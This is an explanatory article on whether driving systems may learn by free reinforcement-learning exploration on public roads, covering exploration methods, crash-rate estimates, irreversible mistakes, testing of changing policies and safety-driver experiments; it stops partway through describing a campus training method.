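# Whether driving systems may learn by free exploration on public roads

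## How a driving system learns by trial and error

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a numerical score for what follows, and adjusts itself to make high-scoring actions more likely. Engineers have used it to train programs that play chess and robots that handle objects, and they now use it to train driving software. The method depends on exploration, which means trying an action other than the one the system currently rates best in order to learn from the result. On a street, a bad trial can injure someone. Developers and regulators therefore have to decide whether a driving system may learn by free exploration on public roads, where only its own estimate of reward would limit the actions it tries.

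### State, action, reward and return

Lane following, which means keeping a car in its lane, is one of the simplest driving tasks and contains all the parts of the method. In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) taught it to a small electric car. The state, which is the information on which the system acts at a given moment, consisted of the image from one forward-facing camera, the current speed and the steering angle. Nobody gave the system a map or told it where the lane was. The action was a steering command between −1 and 1 and a target speed for a conventional controller to match. The reward at each step was the car's forward speed. A run, or episode, ended when the safety driver (a trained person in the test car) took control, so the total reward corresponded to the distance the car covered before someone had to step in.

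The policy, written π, is the rule that turns a state into an action. Here it was a small neural network, and learning meant changing the network's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. Training looks for weights that give the highest expected discounted return:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

Each *r* is the reward at one step, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Kendall and colleagues used 0.9, so a reward ten steps later counts for about 35% of an immediate one, and a reward fifty steps later for about half a percent. If a car makes ten decisions a second, almost nothing beyond the next five seconds affects its choice. That is enough to hold a lane at walking or cycling speed, but it would leave out much of what matters when joining a motorway.

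Kendall and colleagues used two networks. The actor is the policy itself. The critic estimates a quantity called Q(s, a), the return to expect from taking action *a* in state *s* and following the policy from then on. The car stores what happened at every step, and training adjusts the critic until its estimates agree with each other along the recorded path:

$$Q(s,a) \approx r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s'))$$

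where *s′* is the next state. Training then shifts the actor towards actions that the critic scores more highly.

Suppose the car has drifted towards the right-hand edge and the policy currently selects a slight correction to the left. If the car tries a firmer correction and returns to the middle of the lane, the episode continues and the critic's estimate for firm corrections goes up. If it tries steering right, the safety driver grabs the wheel and the estimate for that action goes down. If developers switched exploration off, the car would make only the slight correction, and the critic would have no evidence about either alternative.

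### How exploration produces an action

The oldest and simplest recipe, called epsilon-greedy, suits a system that chooses from a fixed list of actions, say seven steering positions. Most of the time the system takes the action with the highest estimated value. With a small probability ε it picks from the list at random:

$$a_t = \begin{cases} \arg\max_a Q(s_t,a) & \text{with probability } 1-\varepsilon \\ \text{a random action from the list} & \text{with probability } \varepsilon \end{cases}$$

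With ε at 0.1 and ten decisions a second, the car picks a random steering position about once a second. The choice doesn't depend on what is beside the car, and full lock is as likely as a slight adjustment. Developers often lower ε as training goes on.

In their simulator, Kendall and colleagues found that a fixed list of actions made the driving jerky, so they let steering and speed vary continuously and added random noise to the policy's output:

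$$a_t = \pi(s_t) + x_t, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \theta(\mu - x_t) + \sigma z_t$$

Here *z* is drawn from the standard normal distribution at every step, σ sets the size of each new disturbance, μ is the level to which the noise returns (normally zero) and θ sets how fast it returns. This is called an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process. Successive values resemble each other, so the car tends to steer to one side for a few steps instead of jerking back and forth. In the simulator θ was 0.6, so 40% of a disturbance remains at the next step and 16% at the one after. With σ at 0.4, the noise settles at a standard deviation of about 0.44, which is large on a steering scale that runs from −1 to 1. Kendall and colleagues adjusted the noise for the real car. They describe a trade-off in which larger noise takes the car into a wider range of situations but is harder for the safety driver to anticipate than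 smaller noise that fades quickly.

A third recipe builds the randomness into the policy. A stochastic policy outputs a probability distribution over actions, and the car draws its action from that distribution. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, used a policy of this kind at Waymo, the American company that runs driverless taxis. For steering and acceleration the network gives a mean *m* and a spread *d*, both of which depend on the state:

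$$a_t = \tanh\big(m(s_t) + d(s_t)\, z_t\big)$$

The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1. Training can narrow the distribution of actions where one action is clearly best and leave it wide elsewhere. The training objective adds a bonus for the distribution's entropy, a measure of its spread, to keep it from narrowing to a single action too early.

Many newer systems produce a whole trajectory, the car's planned path over the next few seconds, instead of a single command. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes methods that sample several trajectories for the same scene, score each one, and reinforce those that score well relative to the group. If all the samples score about the same, the update carries almost no information. Training also cannot improve a manoeuvre that the policy never produces, and policies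 trained on ordinary human driving tend to produce near-copies of that driving. Engineers therefore have good reason to want wide exploration, though where it should take place is a separate question.

### Imitation learning, and why developers add rewards

Few developers begin with a network that knows nothing. They usually start with imitation learning: they record people driving and train the network to reproduce what the people did. As Yang and colleagues write it, training minimises

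$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(y_i, \pi(o_i)\big)$$

where *o* is a recorded observation, *y* is the human's action or path, and 𝓛 measures the gap between that and the network's output. This requires no trials at all, which makes it attractive for anything that weighs a tonne and a half.

The recordings cover only the situations human drivers got into. A small steering error takes the car somewhere slightly unfamiliar, where the next error is likely to be larger. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the worst case. If a policy errs with probability *p* in the situations the expert visits, it can make as many as *T*²*p* mistakes over *T* steps when it drives the car itself. With an error rate of one in a thousand, that comes to ten mistakes in a hundred steps, compared with an expected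 0.1 if the error rate stayed constant. A car that can get back to familiar situations within a few steps avoids most of this growth, but good drivers' recordings contain few recoveries to copy.

Ross and colleagues saw the effect in a kart-racing game. Adding more laps by a human expert did not make the kart fall off the track less often, because the laps were nearly all alike and did not show how to recover from a mistake. In their remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), the current policy drives, the expert gives the correct steering for each situation it reaches, and the policy is retrained with these answers added to the data. After 15 rounds the kart no longer fell off. The method works because the kart gets into trouble first, which does no harm in a game.

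Reinforcement learning offers another way out, because a reward function can score a situation whether or not any human ever drove into it. It can also capture things that copying misses. Yang and colleagues point out that two trajectories may lie equally far from the human's path although one of them involves needless hard braking. Lu and colleagues combined both sources of guidance in one objective:

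$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\log \pi(a\mid s)\big]$$

The first term is the discounted return, the second rewards agreement with the human data *D*, and λ sets the balance. The reward depended only on how close the car was to other vehicles and to the road edge. Using data from more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, the combined method had over 38% fewer failures (collisions or leaving the road) in the hardest scenarios than imitation alone. Reinforcement learning alone also did worse than the combination, and its car swerved and accelerated abruptly. All of this took place in simulation, where other road users replayed their recorded movements regardless of what the car did, so the figure is weak evidence of crash rates in traffic that reacts.

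Driving systems today usually learn first by imitation and then from rewards, although most of the second stage does not yet involve much trial and error. Most of it still uses recorded situations, according to *LaWanle* (2026), a study of why driving models fail at simple turns. *OPTED* (2026), on fine-tuning policies that drive from raw sensor data, adds that nobody had yet demonstrated practical reinforcement learning for such policies at the scale that superhuman driving would require. Some systems do learn by trial and error. For *DriveZero* (2026), researchers trained a policy from scratch by reinforcement learning in interactive worlds built from real driving logs, and it outperformed the human demonstrations in those logs. That policy received privileged information about the scene, however, and the researchers judged the camera-only policy meant for a real car to be poorly suited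 to exploration on that scale.

### Exploring, changing weights and collecting data

"Learning on the road" can mean that a car tries unusual actions to see what happens, that its weights change on board while it is in use (learning in the field), or that it records its driving for engineers to use later. In the last case the policy is frozen, meaning that its weights do not change between approved software releases. A car can do any one of these without the others.

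Kendall and colleagues separated exploration from learning in their software. The car added noise to its actions and updated its weights in training runs, and did neither in test runs. During early episodes it explored without learning in the field. It added noise but skipped the update so that it could first gather varied experience. Even in ordinary training runs, exploration and learning alternated, because the computer updated the network while the safety driver moved the car back to the middle of the lane. A car could also learn without exploring, by always taking its best-rated action and adjusting its weights on board whenever its driver corrected it.

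In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used a frozen policy to collect training data from production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Each time a human took over, the car saved the 30 seconds before and the 30 seconds after. The researchers kept 11,162 of these segments and used them to retrain part of the model offline. The cars followed whichever plan the deployed model ranked highest, so none of them tried a manoeuvre for the sake of learning.

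Waymo does all of this, but in different places. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two loops. In the inner loop, the policy learns by reinforcement in a simulator. The outer loop starts from the fleet's real driving. An automated critic flags poor behaviour, and the company generates better alternatives, trains on them and tests the result in simulation. Waymo puts the new version in its cars only after finding no unreasonable risk under its safety framework.

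Exploration and learning in the field carry different risks. An exploratory swerve is dangerous when the car makes it, even if it changes none of the policy's weights. Learning in the field, even without deliberate exploration, can put a policy on the road that nobody has tested in its current form. A frozen policy may also have serious faults, but testers have had the chance to look for them before release.

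### Where trials can take place

Trials can take place in simulation, on a closed track, or on a public road with or without a safety driver. A simulated crash hurts nobody, but the value of a simulated trial depends on how realistically the simulator responds. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares replaying a recording to stepping into a video, because the surrounding traffic moves but doesn't react to the car. In closed-loop simulation the traffic does react, which the company says makes reinforcement learning possible.

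A closed track adds real brakes, cameras and weather, and is meant to keep the public away. Kendall and colleagues used 250 metres of private road, but other drivers still turned up wanting to use it. The software had an "undo" command that discarded such episodes and restored the earlier network. On public roads, a safety driver can correct a bad action if there is time. Yang and colleagues note that most academic groups struggle to get the vehicles, safety drivers and permits this requires. Without a safety driver, nobody in the car is responsible for stopping a bad trial. By August 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 200 million miles fully autonomously, on software that the company releases in the way just described.

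Regulators already consider similar settings for testing a system, though not for teaching it. A proposed United Nations regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to validate their systems virtually, on tracks and in the real world.

The British standards body BSI, in its vocabulary entry *Automated driving system (ADS)* (2022), defines an ADS as hardware and software that together can perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis. The term covers levels 3 to 5 on the driving automation scale published by the engineering standards organisation SAE. A level 2 car may steer and control its speed, but it only assists the driver. European Union rules published on EUR-Lex require the driver of a level 2 car to supervise both the system and the surroundings. The cars that Ren and colleagues studied also rely on human supervision, so they fit the description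 of level 2 better than the definition of an ADS.

Most ADSs work only within an operational design domain, the conditions the developer designed them for, such as certain streets, speeds and kinds of weather. The domain restricts where and when the car drives itself, but not which steering and speed commands a learning policy may try there.

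## What random actions cost in traffic

An operational design domain restricts a learning car to suitable streets, but a car exploring freely on those streets could still steer towards a cyclist. The safety argument against free exploration is that random actions injure people, and no later improvement undoes an injury. Crashes are also so rare that a system which learns about them only by crashing learns very slowly. In addition, test driving cannot establish that a policy is safe if the policy keeps changing during the test.

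### How often an exploring car would crash

Take a car that makes ten decisions a second and explores by the epsilon-greedy recipe with ε at 0.001, so that one decision in a thousand is random. It makes 36,000 decisions an hour, 36 of them at random. Most of the random ones will do no harm, because the road nearby is empty or because the next decision, a tenth of a second later, corrects the mistake. Suppose that one in 10,000 causes a crash. This figure is an assumption, not a measurement, and the result depends heavily on it. The expected number of crashes per hour is then

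$$36{,}000 \times 0.001 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = 0.0036$$

or one crash about every 278 hours. At an average of 30 mph, the car crashes about every 8,300 miles. A hundred such cars driving day and night would have eight or nine crashes a day.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock 2016), a report from the American research organisation RAND, gives a rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles for human drivers in the United States in 2013, or one every 526,000 miles. Including an estimate of unreported crashes, the rate is 382, or one every 262,000 miles. These figures are old, but the death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013, and the American road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), estimates a similar 1.10 for 2025, down from 1.19 in 2024. Based on the reported crash rate, exploration alone would make the car crash about 63 times as often as a human driver. Any crashes that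 the policy causes without exploring would add to this.

The result changes in proportion to the assumption:

| Chance that a random action causes a crash | Miles between crashes due to exploration | Multiple of the reported human crash rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 830 | 630 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8,300 | 63 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 83,000 | 6.3 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 830,000 | 0.63 |

If about one random action in 630,000 causes a crash, exploration adds as many crashes as a human driver has in total. Raising ε to 0.1, a common value in early training, would divide every figure in the middle column by 100.

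Some evidence about the effects of random actions comes from fault injection, in which engineers deliberately corrupt values inside a system and watch what happens. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) did this in simulation to two driving systems, one from NVIDIA and Baidu's Apollo. A corrupted command resembles an exploratory action, since the car does something its policy would not have chosen. They counted a situation as hazardous if the car came within a metre of the nearest obstacle in its path or strayed 0.8 metres from the centre of its lane. About 5,000 random injections produced no hazards. Fresh commands replaced the bad ones before the error could build up, and a controller smoothed out sudden changes. But 5,000 trials are too few to rule out a hazard rate of one in 10,000.

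The researchers then used a statistical model of Apollo to search for moments when a single corrupted value would matter. They considered 98,400 possible faults in each of three urban scenarios. The model flagged none in a scenario where the other vehicles were all in another lane, 0.20% in the second scenario and 0.36% in the third. Of the 561 flagged faults, 460 produced a hazard in simulation, nearly always a collision with a pedestrian. That is about one in 640 of all the faults considered, much higher than the assumed one in 10,000. The comparison is loose because these faults pushed values to their extremes, and many corrupted what the car perceived, such as whether an obstacle was there, rather than its commands. Still, one in 10,000 does not look wildly pessimistic for a busy street.

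All 460 hazards arose in just 68 of 7,200 camera frames, such as those where a pedestrian had just come into view. An epsilon-greedy car is as likely to act at random in those frames as in any others.

### Why a sustained deviation is worse than a single odd action

If a random steering command accelerates a car sideways at 2 metres per second squared, the car moves one centimetre in the first tenth of a second, and the policy can steer back. If the push continues, the car will have moved one metre after one second and four metres after two, which is more than the width of most lanes. The displacement grows with the square of the time, so the duration of the push matters more than its strength.

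Independent random values (white noise) rarely add up to a long deviation, because a push to the left tends to cancel a push to the right. Correlated noise, such as the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise that Kendall and colleagues used, does add up. *CubeDAgger* (2025), a method for teaching robots with an expert's help, uses the similar red noise, in which a fixed share of each value carries over to the next. If that share is 90%, the sum of ten successive values, or one second of driving, is typically 2.7 times as large as with white noise of the same strength, though no single command would look unusual.

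In *Fade to... Red?* (2026), López and Cruz measured the effect on a simulated robot arm, letting noise alone drive it for episodes of 50 steps. The gripper reached an average of 24.5 cm from its starting point with white noise and 61.4 cm with red noise, which also made the movement much smoother. They recommend red noise for training robots because it widens the range of movement without slowing learning, and the smoother motion is easier on the hardware. Strongly correlated noise can also drive a robot into the boundaries of its workspace, according to López and Cruz, and for a car those boundaries are the next lane and the pavement.

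Jha and colleagues tested two driving systems in simulation. A single frame of full throttle at a random moment caused no hazard in either system. In one run, 30 consecutive frames of full throttle did cause a hazard, because the car had no time left to brake. In Apollo, 20 frames were enough, which is under three seconds at the 7.5 frames a second used in the tests.

Developers therefore cannot solve the problem by choosing the gentlest noise. An odd command that lasts a tenth of a second has almost no effect, so it is fairly safe, but the car learns almost nothing from it. To test whether a different line through a junction works better, the car has to follow that line for several seconds. But according to *Colored Noise in PPO* (2023), noise with more correlation over time tends to take a learner through a wider range of states, which can improve or harm learning depending on the task.

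### Mistakes that a learner cannot take back

A fatal crash violates an assumption made in much of the theory of reinforcement learning. The assumption, called ergodicity, is that a learner can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. A chess program, for example, can start another game after it loses.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved what happens to a very thorough learner without it. Their main theorem concerns agents that are strongly asymptotically optimal. In any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, such an agent eventually does as well as anything could from the position it is then in:

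$$V^{*}(h_t) - V^{\pi}(h_t) \to 0 \quad \text{with probability } 1$$

Here *h* is everything that has happened up to time *t*. V^π is the agent's expected discounted reward from then on, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and V\* is the highest value any policy could achieve. This standard is low enough that an agent stuck in a trap with no exit meets it, because no other policy would do better from inside the trap.

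The theorem also assumes that no course of action in the real environment brings near-maximal reward for ever, which Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven assumption. Under that assumption, any given event E will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. Inaccessible means roughly that, after some point, the agent never again has a recognisable chance of bringing E about. If E is a fatal crash, a car that met the definition would eventually either have one or become unable to have one. A car that can no longer crash can hardly be driving in traffic, and Cohen and colleagues describe an agent in that position as incapacitated.

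The proof works by showing that the agent must try everything, again and again. Suppose it gave up swerving across the centre line after a hundred attempts. There is a computable environment that behaves exactly like the real one for the first hundred swerves and then, on the next, pays the maximum reward for ever. The agent has no evidence that it isn't in that environment, and the definition requires it to do well there too, so it has to swerve again. The same holds after any number of attempts. If each swerve carries at least a probability δ of a fatal crash, the chance of having avoided one after *n* swerves is at most

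$$(1-\delta)^n$$

which shrinks to zero. With δ at 0.01, it falls to 5% after about 300 swerves.

The theorem does not describe any real driving system, because no developer needs a car that would do well in every computable world. It also covers unlimited time and gives no rate. Cohen and colleagues point out that epsilon-greedy exploration is too simple to be asymptotically optimal in this general sense. With a fixed ε it has a similar defect, since every action on the list always has some probability of being chosen, but the waiting times vary enormously. With ε at 0.001 and seven steering positions, the probability of one particular sequence of ten random choices is about 4 in 10³⁹, so it will never happen in practice. For single bad actions, the timescale is the 278 hours calculated above.

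A driving fleet also differs from the theorem's lone agent because it can recover from a crash that destroys one car. The developer still has the recording and the other cars, and the policy can improve as a result. The theorem still applies to people outside the car, because E can be any event, including a pedestrian's death, which later improvements to the policy cannot undo.

A learner can avoid the theorem's conclusion by ruling some things out in advance. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He was right never to test it, even though that left the question unsettled. Cohen and colleagues show the same behaviour in a small example. One action always gives a reward of ½. Another gives nothing at first but may start giving a reward of 1 at some unknown step. An agent that weighs its beliefs by probability tries the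 second action at the start, when there is a 25% chance that it gives the reward immediately. If the agent tries the action at step 100 and still gets nothing, the probability that the action will ever give a reward has dropped to 1 in 103, and another try is no longer worth giving up the certain ½. The agent then stops exploring, even though it may be missing a larger reward.

Most driving systems start with imitation learning, so they are already very unlikely to drive into oncoming traffic when exploration begins. This protects people only to the extent that what the system has learned is correct and survives later training. Exploration methods such as epsilon-greedy remove this protection at each random choice, because they give every action some probability regardless of what the policy has learned.

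The other way to avoid dangerous exploration is to leave it to a mentor. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent, Mentee, that hands a decision to a mentor when it expects to learn enough from exploring, then watches what follows. They proved that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the share of decisions it hands over falls to zero. They tested it on a 10 by 10 grid where each square had a one in five chance of holding a permanent trap. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee handed over about 7% of its decisions and collected more reward than either the mentor or three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee's exploration is as safe as its mentor, but when acting on its own it can still enter a trap if it wrongly assumes that a new situation resembles an old one. A safety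 driver in a test car provides less protection than such a mentor, because the car starts the risky action and the driver has to notice and correct it.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied how much help a learner needs from a mentor. They measure success by the probability of never having a catastrophe, found by multiplying together the probabilities of avoiding one at each decision. This measure is demanding for a car, because even if every decision is safe with probability 0.999999, a car that makes 36,000 decisions an hour has a 96% chance of getting through one hour and less than a 3% chance of getting through a hundred. They proved that, in general, a learner must either keep asking its mentor for help forever or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of acting is simple enough that a learner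 could pick it up if mistakes were harmless, there is a method that makes both the rate of questions and the shortfall relative to the mentor approach zero. A follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), describes the basic rule: the learner acts alone in situations close to those it has already asked about, and asks in the rest. In that model the learner gets feedback only from the mentor. It can observe whether a catastrophe has occurred but not how probable one was, so a choice that was nearly certain to cause a disaster but happened not to looks the same as a safe one.

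### Learning from events that almost never happen

Even if society accepted the crashes, a system that learned from them would face a statistical problem, which *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) illustrates with overtaking. An attempt without a crash earns a total reward between −1 and 1, depending on how well it goes. A crash, which happens with probability *p*, earns −*r*, and the designer has to choose *r*.

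A small penalty rewards recklessness. Say that a completed overtake earns 1 and an abandoned one earns −1. A cautious policy completes 90% of its attempts and never crashes, so it averages 0.8. A pushy policy completes 99% and crashes once in a million attempts. Without the penalty it averages 0.98. If *r* is 1,000, the crashes lower that average by only 0.001, and training will favour the pushy policy. The cautious policy comes out ahead only if

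$$p\,r > 0.98 - 0.80 = 0.18$$

so that *r* has to exceed 180,000. If pushing in brought a larger gain, *r* would have to be larger still. Since ordinary rewards differ by at most 2, the penalty has to be of the order of 1/*p* for the crash to count reliably against everything else. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues ask for much more than 1/*p*.

A penalty of that size makes the total reward *R* vary enormously from one attempt to the next. The variance is the average of *R*² minus the square of the average of *R*. Crashes alone contribute *pr*² to the first quantity, and the average of *R* cannot be further from zero than *pr* + (1 − *p*). This gives

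$$\operatorname{Var}(R) \;\ge\; p r^2 - \big(pr + 1 - p\big)^2$$

If *r* = 1/*p*, the first term is 1/*p* and the second is less than 4. For a crash probability of one in a million, the variance is therefore about a million and the standard deviation about 1,000, even though nearly every attempt earns between −1 and 1.

The average over *N* independent attempts has a standard error of √(Var/*N*). To bring it down to 0.1 takes

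$$N = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(R)}{0.1^2} \approx \frac{1{,}000{,}000}{0.01} = 100 \text{ million attempts}$$

Those attempts would include about 100 crashes. The estimate would still be coarse compared with the difference between the cautious and pushy policies, which was only 0.18 before the penalty. An episode in Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' merging task lasts about 25 seconds, so 100 million episodes would take 79 years of continuous merging, or nearly ten months for a fleet of 100 cars. The developer would then know the average reward of one policy in one manoeuvre. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues would like a crash probability nearer one in a billion, which would require 100 billion attempts for the same precision.

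Training also proceeds in batches, most of which are misleading. A batch of 10,000 attempts by the pushy policy has a 99% chance of containing no crash. The data then show only that pushing in works, so the update makes the policy pushier. A single crash lowers the batch's average reward by 100, which outweighs everything else in the batch, and the update penalizes whatever the car did on that attempt, whether or not it contributed to the crash. The standard way to reduce such noise is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the typical reward, before each update. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that this would not help enough here, because the baseline would depend on the same few crashes. They conclude that the rules against collision should stay outside the learned part of the system.

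The derivation assumes that crashes are the learner's only evidence of danger, but a reward function can also include measures such as the distances that Lu and colleagues used. These change long before a crash. When Jha and colleagues corrupted Apollo's outputs at random for 10 to 100 frames in a row, no run became hazardous, but the smallest distance to an obstacle fell from 8.7 to 8.0 metres, and the largest drift from the lane centre rose from 0.34 to 0.70 metres. A learner scored on these distances would not need a million attempts to detect that it was driving worse.

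This reply largely answers the objection for common kinds of danger. It also relies on whoever chooses the measure to choose well. A car can keep a generous distance from every vehicle and still misjudge a child hidden behind a parked van, because the score doesn't include the distance to anything the sensors haven't detected. Crashes that give no measurable warning remain as rare in the training data as before.

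### Testing a policy that keeps changing

Even a policy that learned well would need testing. The simplest test is to drive a long way without a death. If a car has a fatal crash with probability *F* in each mile, the chance that it completes *n* miles without one is

$$(1-F)^n \approx e^{-Fn}$$

A tester who wants 95% confidence that the true rate is below *F* needs enough miles that a car with rate *F* would get through them only 5% of the time. Setting the expression to 0.05 gives

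$$n = \frac{\ln 20}{F} \approx \frac{3}{F}$$

which statisticians call the rule of three. With the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, *n* comes to about 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that 100 cars averaging 25 mph, day and night, would need about 12.5 years.

That minimum assumes that nobody dies during the test. With one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Showing that a car is better than human drivers takes far more. If the car's true death rate is 20% lower, Kalra and Paddock calculate that the test needs 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The minimum also rises as roads get safer. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates 0.99 deaths per 100 million miles for the first quarter of 2026, which raises the minimum to about 303 million miles.

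These distances looked impossible in 2016, when Google's test fleet had driven 1.3 million miles. They no longer do, since Waymo, which grew out of that project, has passed 200 million. But the calculation assumes that every mile tests the same driving policy, and a policy that learns in the field changes with every update. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) points out that a constant failure rate may suit an unchanging vehicle in statistically unchanging conditions.

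Suppose Kalra and Paddock's 100 cars share one policy that updates once a day, so that each version drives 60,000 miles. If none of the cars crashes that day, the rule of three supports only the claim that this version crashes less than once every 20,000 miles. The reported human rate is one crash every 526,000 miles. By the time the day's evidence has been collected, the next version is already on the road. If each car learned separately, the policies would diverge, and each version would have only 600 miles of evidence. Miles driven with random actions also measure the safety of the exploring car, whose crash rate may be quite different once exploration is turned off.

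Miles driven by successive versions of the software probably can't be added together to show that it is reliable. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), test driving supports a reliability claim only for the version that did the driving, and data from earlier versions are unlikely to be usable for machine-learned components, because nobody can explain well enough what the models do. Engineers can often identify which lines of conventional software changed and argue that braking does not depend on them, but this is harder with a neural network, where the same weights contribute to many decisions. An update meant to improve merging can change how the car responds to a cyclist at dusk, and the next day's driving may not include a situation that reveals the change.

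Discarding all the old evidence would also be a mistake, since a version that differs slightly from a well-tested one is surely likely to be safer than an unknown system. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, criticise current practice for counting either all of the old evidence or none of it, and they propose a way to count part of it. An assessor states how confident they are that the car is no more likely to fail after a change than before. The method then finds the lowest confidence justified by any set of prior beliefs consistent with that statement. In their example, the assessor is 90% confident that things have not got worse, and 1,000 failure-free scenarios from before the change count as much as about 120 new ones. The value of old evidence also levels off, so ten times as many old scenarios would not count as much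 as ten times as many new ones.

In that example, driving conditions changed from winter to summer while the software stayed the same. Weather and traffic records can support the belief that summer is no worse. For a policy update, the equivalent evidence would have to come from something other than the miles in question. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work, although *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes related methods for vehicles that evolve, which also assume improvement. Free exploration gives little reason to assume this, because the policy changes when its estimated reward goes up, and a reward estimate from a few thousand trips contains almost no information about fatal crashes.

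The small size of each update, which defenders of continual learning can cite, gives only a weak guarantee of safety. Suppose that in every situation the new version chooses the same action as the old one with probability at least 1 − *d*. Over *T* decisions, the chance that the two versions ever act differently is at most *Td*, so the update can raise the probability of a crash by at most *Td*. In an hour of driving, *T* is 36,000. A human driver at 30 mph has a reported crash about once in 17,500 hours. To guarantee that an update adds less risk than the human crash rate, *d* would have to be below about 1.6 in a billion, and the car would learn almost nothing from an update that small. Most real updates will do far less harm than the worst case allows, but showing this for a particular update requires testing it.

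More frequent events can be measured over fewer miles. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, it takes 3.9 million failure-free miles to show that a system matches the human rate of reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes, compared with 275 million for deaths. Near misses and hard braking are more common still, so a fleet operator can detect within days that a new version brakes hard twice as often. Estimating the effect on deaths from such events requires knowing how often they lead to one, and that ratio may differ between versions. The estimate is especially doubtful if the policy has learned from rewards that penalise near misses, because training can remove the near misses that the sensors record and leave the rare failures that come without warning.

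Developers can also base the amount of driving on the evidence of safety so far. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes confidence bootstrapping, in which a staged deployment limits early risk while failure-free driving gradually supports stronger predictions. This exposes fewer people to a bad version, but each version has to stay unchanged long enough to collect the evidence that would justify the next stage.

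## Learning on a real car with a safety driver

The crash rates calculated above assume that nobody corrects a bad action before it does harm. A safety driver often can, and the car also learns from each intervention, because it marks a mistake. Researchers have trained real vehicles from scratch this way in 15 minutes to about three hours, but they did so on a private road and a university campus. The method also relies on a person who reacts quickly, stays alert and keeps finding mistakes to correct.

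### A quarter of a kilometre of private road

Kendall and colleagues describe their 2018 experiment as the first in which deep reinforcement learning (which uses a many-layered neural network) drove a full-sized car. The car was a Renault Twizy, an electric two-seater weighing 500 kg. The network started from random weights, and all the computing was done on board. An episode ended if the car exceeded 10 km/h or if the safety driver took control because the car had left its lane and could not recover. Moving the car back to the middle of the lane took about 10 seconds, and updating the network took about 25 seconds.

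They compared two learning methods against two policies that did not learn. One method learned from raw camera images. The other first compressed each image into a short list of numbers, using a second network that they trained during five episodes of purely random driving.

| How the car chose its actions | Training on the road | Distance per intervention | Interventions on the 250 m route |
|---|---|---|---|
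| Random noise | None | 7.35 m | 34 |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | None | 22.7 m | 11 |
| Policy learned from raw images | 35 episodes, 298.8 m, 37 minutes | 143.2 m | 1 |
| Policy learned from compressed images | 11 episodes, 195.5 m, 15 minutes | No interventions | 0 |

The better variant learned to follow the lane after driving less than the length of the road, in episodes that averaged 18 metres. It helped that Kendall and colleagues had already chosen the learning settings in a simulator. They also found in the simulator that ending episodes before the car got into serious trouble produced a better policy.

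The result is very weak evidence of safety. By the rule of three, 250 metres without an intervention supports only the claim that the car needs one less than once every 83 metres. The test used the same road as the training, and the table gives the best performance of each variant. The exploration noise had also hardly faded by the end, since it halved every 250 episodes and was still at 97% of its initial strength after 11.

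The car also learned nothing about traffic, because the researchers undid every episode that other drivers interrupted. The reward did not depend on reaching a particular destination, and Kendall and colleagues point out that a car with this reward might learn to avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as right turns in Britain.

### A few hours on a university campus

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Learning to Mastery*, trained a vehicle on the campus roads of Tianjin University in China, where pedestrians, bicycles and vehicles passed at random. A campus is closer to a public street than an empty private road is, but it still lacks much of what a city driver has to deal with. A human operator could take over at any time with a button, the steering wheel or the pedals.

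Perception was easier for this vehicle than for the Twizy. Its software detected obstacles with lidar (a laser scanner), cameras and radar, and turned the results into a list of 240 distances. It also gave the policy the vehicle's offset from the lane centre, its heading and the next 30 checkpoints on the route.

The method, called H-DSAC, has no reward function. It learns what the operator wants from the interventions. Whenever the operator takes over, the software records both the human's action and the action that the policy would have taken in the same situation. Training pushes the estimated value of the first towards +1 and of the second towards −1:

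$$Q(s, a_{\text{human}}) \to +1, \qquad Q(s, a_{\text{car}}) \to -1$$

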